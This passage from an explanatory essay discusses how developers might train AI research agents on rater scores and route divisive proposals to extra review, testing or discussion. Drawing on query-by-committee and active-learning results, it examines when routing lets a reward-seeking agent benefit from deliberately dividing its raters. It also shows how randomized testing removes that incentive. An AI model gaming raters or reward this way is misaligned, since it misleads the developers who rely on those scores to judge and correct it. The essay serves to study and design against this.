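Developers could reserve part of the training for conceptual questions and use raters' judgments to reward proposals about them. That would preserve work on these questions, but the agent would again earn its reward before any evidence arrived, and the training would have all the weaknesses of whichever scoring rule they used. They could also leave conceptual proposals out of the training.

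### Using disagreement to decide what to examine

*Disagreement routing* means using disagreement to decide which proposals get further attention, without rewarding the agent for it. For example, developers could train the agent on the average score, then send its most divisive proposals to more reviewers, a discussion or an experiment. Testing only the 50 most divisive of 1,000 proposals would cost about $145,000 at the rates Si and colleagues paid in 2025, compared with $2.9 million for testing all of them.

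The idea resembles query by committee, a machine learning method in which a learner chooses which questions to ask. In *Query by committee*, Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky trained several models on the same data and asked next about the case on which the models disagreed most. In one of their examples, the high-low game, a learner looks for a hidden threshold by asking whether numbers are above or below it. If one model puts the threshold at 0.4 and another at 0.6, they agree about 0.9 but disagree about 0.5, so 0.5 is the better number to ask about.

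Well-chosen questions can locate an answer much faster than random ones. If a threshold lies somewhere between 0 and 1, ten questions that each halve the remaining range narrow it to about a thousandth of its original size, while ten random questions leave about a sixth on average. Freund, Seung and colleagues (1992), in *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee*, proved that a committee of two can make errors fall exponentially with the number of questions, as long as each question provides some minimum amount of information.

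Some disagreement isn't worth asking about. *Beyond Labels* (2026) describes a system that learns from people's answers and subtracts each model's own uncertainty when scoring what to ask. If two models both rate a word such as "table" as equally likely to get a positive or a negative label, the score for asking about it is zero. If one model gives a 95% probability to a positive label and the other gives 95% to a negative one, the score is about 0.71 out of 1. The equivalent for proposals would be to ask raters how sure they are and prioritize disputes between confident raters.

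Confident raters may still differ only in taste, or have read the proposal differently. A routing rule based only on the spread of scores would also choose C before B. Developers could therefore ask each rater in advance for two scores, one that applies if the proposed test succeeds and one that applies if it fails. If a sceptic would raise a 3 to an 8 after a success, the test is worth running. If no rater's score would change with the result, the money would be better spent elsewhere.

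Query by committee also ignores cases on which every model agrees. *Activized Learning* (2011) explains that this loses nothing if one of the models is right, because their shared answer must then be correct. Nobody can guarantee that one member of an expert panel is right, so testing a few randomly chosen proposals on which the experts agree would help reveal mistakes they all make.

Surprising results can guide attention in a similar way. In *StatefulDiscovery* (Chen, Liu and Yang, 2026), an agent compared each result with what it expected and used surprises as possible starting points for new investigations. Success was measured separately. A claim counted as high quality only if a judge model rated both its evidence and its value at least 4 out of 5. In 31 of 40 tasks, the judge preferred the system's claims to those of its closest rival. The system had several other new features, so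 it isn't clear how much the use of surprises contributed.

### When the incentive comes back

Routing removes the incentive to divide raters only if the extra attention doesn't affect the reward.

Suppose developers send divisive proposals to a second panel and let each proposal keep the better of its two average scores. The first panel's bad luck then no longer matters. If scores follow a bell curve and each panel has five raters, the better of the two averages is higher than a single average by

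0.56 × standard deviation / √5,

or about 0.25 standard deviations. The second panel therefore works like a variance bonus with a λ of 0.25. B would now earn about 7.25 instead of 6.6, more than A's 7, but C would also gain, from 5 to about 5.9. Using the second average alone, or the average of both panels, would remove the bonus.

Discussion can also bring the incentive back. If only divisive proposals get detailed comments, and the agent is scored on its revised proposal, it has a reason to divide raters to get help. Training the agent further on proposals that succeeded after routing could have the same effect, because proposals that raters agreed on could not enter that training set.

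Developers can use the extra evidence without paying for attention if they choose proposals for testing at random, with known probabilities. Divisive proposals can have a higher probability, as long as every proposal has some chance. The reward for an untested proposal is its first average score, and the reward for a tested one is

reward = first score + (final score − first score) / probability of testing.

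Suppose B's score would rise from 6.6 to 8.6 after a test. If B has a 50% chance of being tested, it earns 10.6 (6.6 + 2/0.5) when tested and 6.6 otherwise, for an average of 8.6. If the chance is only 10%, it earns 26.6 (6.6 + 2/0.1) when tested, and the average is still 8.6. Becoming more divisive changes how often the agent gets tested but not its average reward. However, training becomes much noisier, especially when the chance of a test is low, and the reward again depends on results, so it has the weaknesses described above.

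Even if routing never affects the reward, a reward-seeking agent might believe that it does and try to divide its raters anyway.

### Would there be any contested insights left to route?

A more basic objection is that training on the average could remove the contested insights before anyone can route them. Suppose an agent starts with 80% solid proposals like A, 10% insights like B and 10% provocations like C. If B's slightly lower score reduces its odds relative to A by a fifth in each round, insights will make up only about 1.3% of proposals after ten rounds and 0.1% after twenty.

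Provocations would disappear much faster than insights, because C's average is 2 points below A's while B's is only 0.4 below. If every 0.4-point gap has the same effect, C loses about two-thirds of its odds each round. After ten rounds, a batch of 1,000 proposals would contain about 13 insights and almost certainly no provocations, so routing by disagreement would work well for a while. After twenty rounds, the batch would contain only one or two insights.

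Using language models as raters could speed up the loss of novelty. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites a finding that reviews written by language models focus more on technical validity and less on novelty than expert reviews do. An agent trained on the average of such reviews would probably produce sound proposals with few new ideas.

Developers could avoid some of this by replacing some training with search. In the automated experiments that Si, Yang and colleagues ran, a search that built on earlier ideas without changing the model's parameters raised accuracy on the mathematics task from 48.0% to 69.4%, compared with 68.8% for the best student in a Stanford class. The search used stronger models than the training experiment did, so the comparison isn't exact. Even with search, only one of the three models kept clearly improving as the search continued.

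In the follow-up to AutoDiscovery, giving the search a reward based on updated beliefs produced almost the same number of genuine surprises as the old reward. The researchers then made the system skip hypotheses that earlier discoveries already helped to answer and favour those least like anything it had tested, which increased the number of genuine surprises by 31% on average. A team could do something similar with research proposals by asking a lightly trained agent for many different ideas and routing the ones its raters disagree on.
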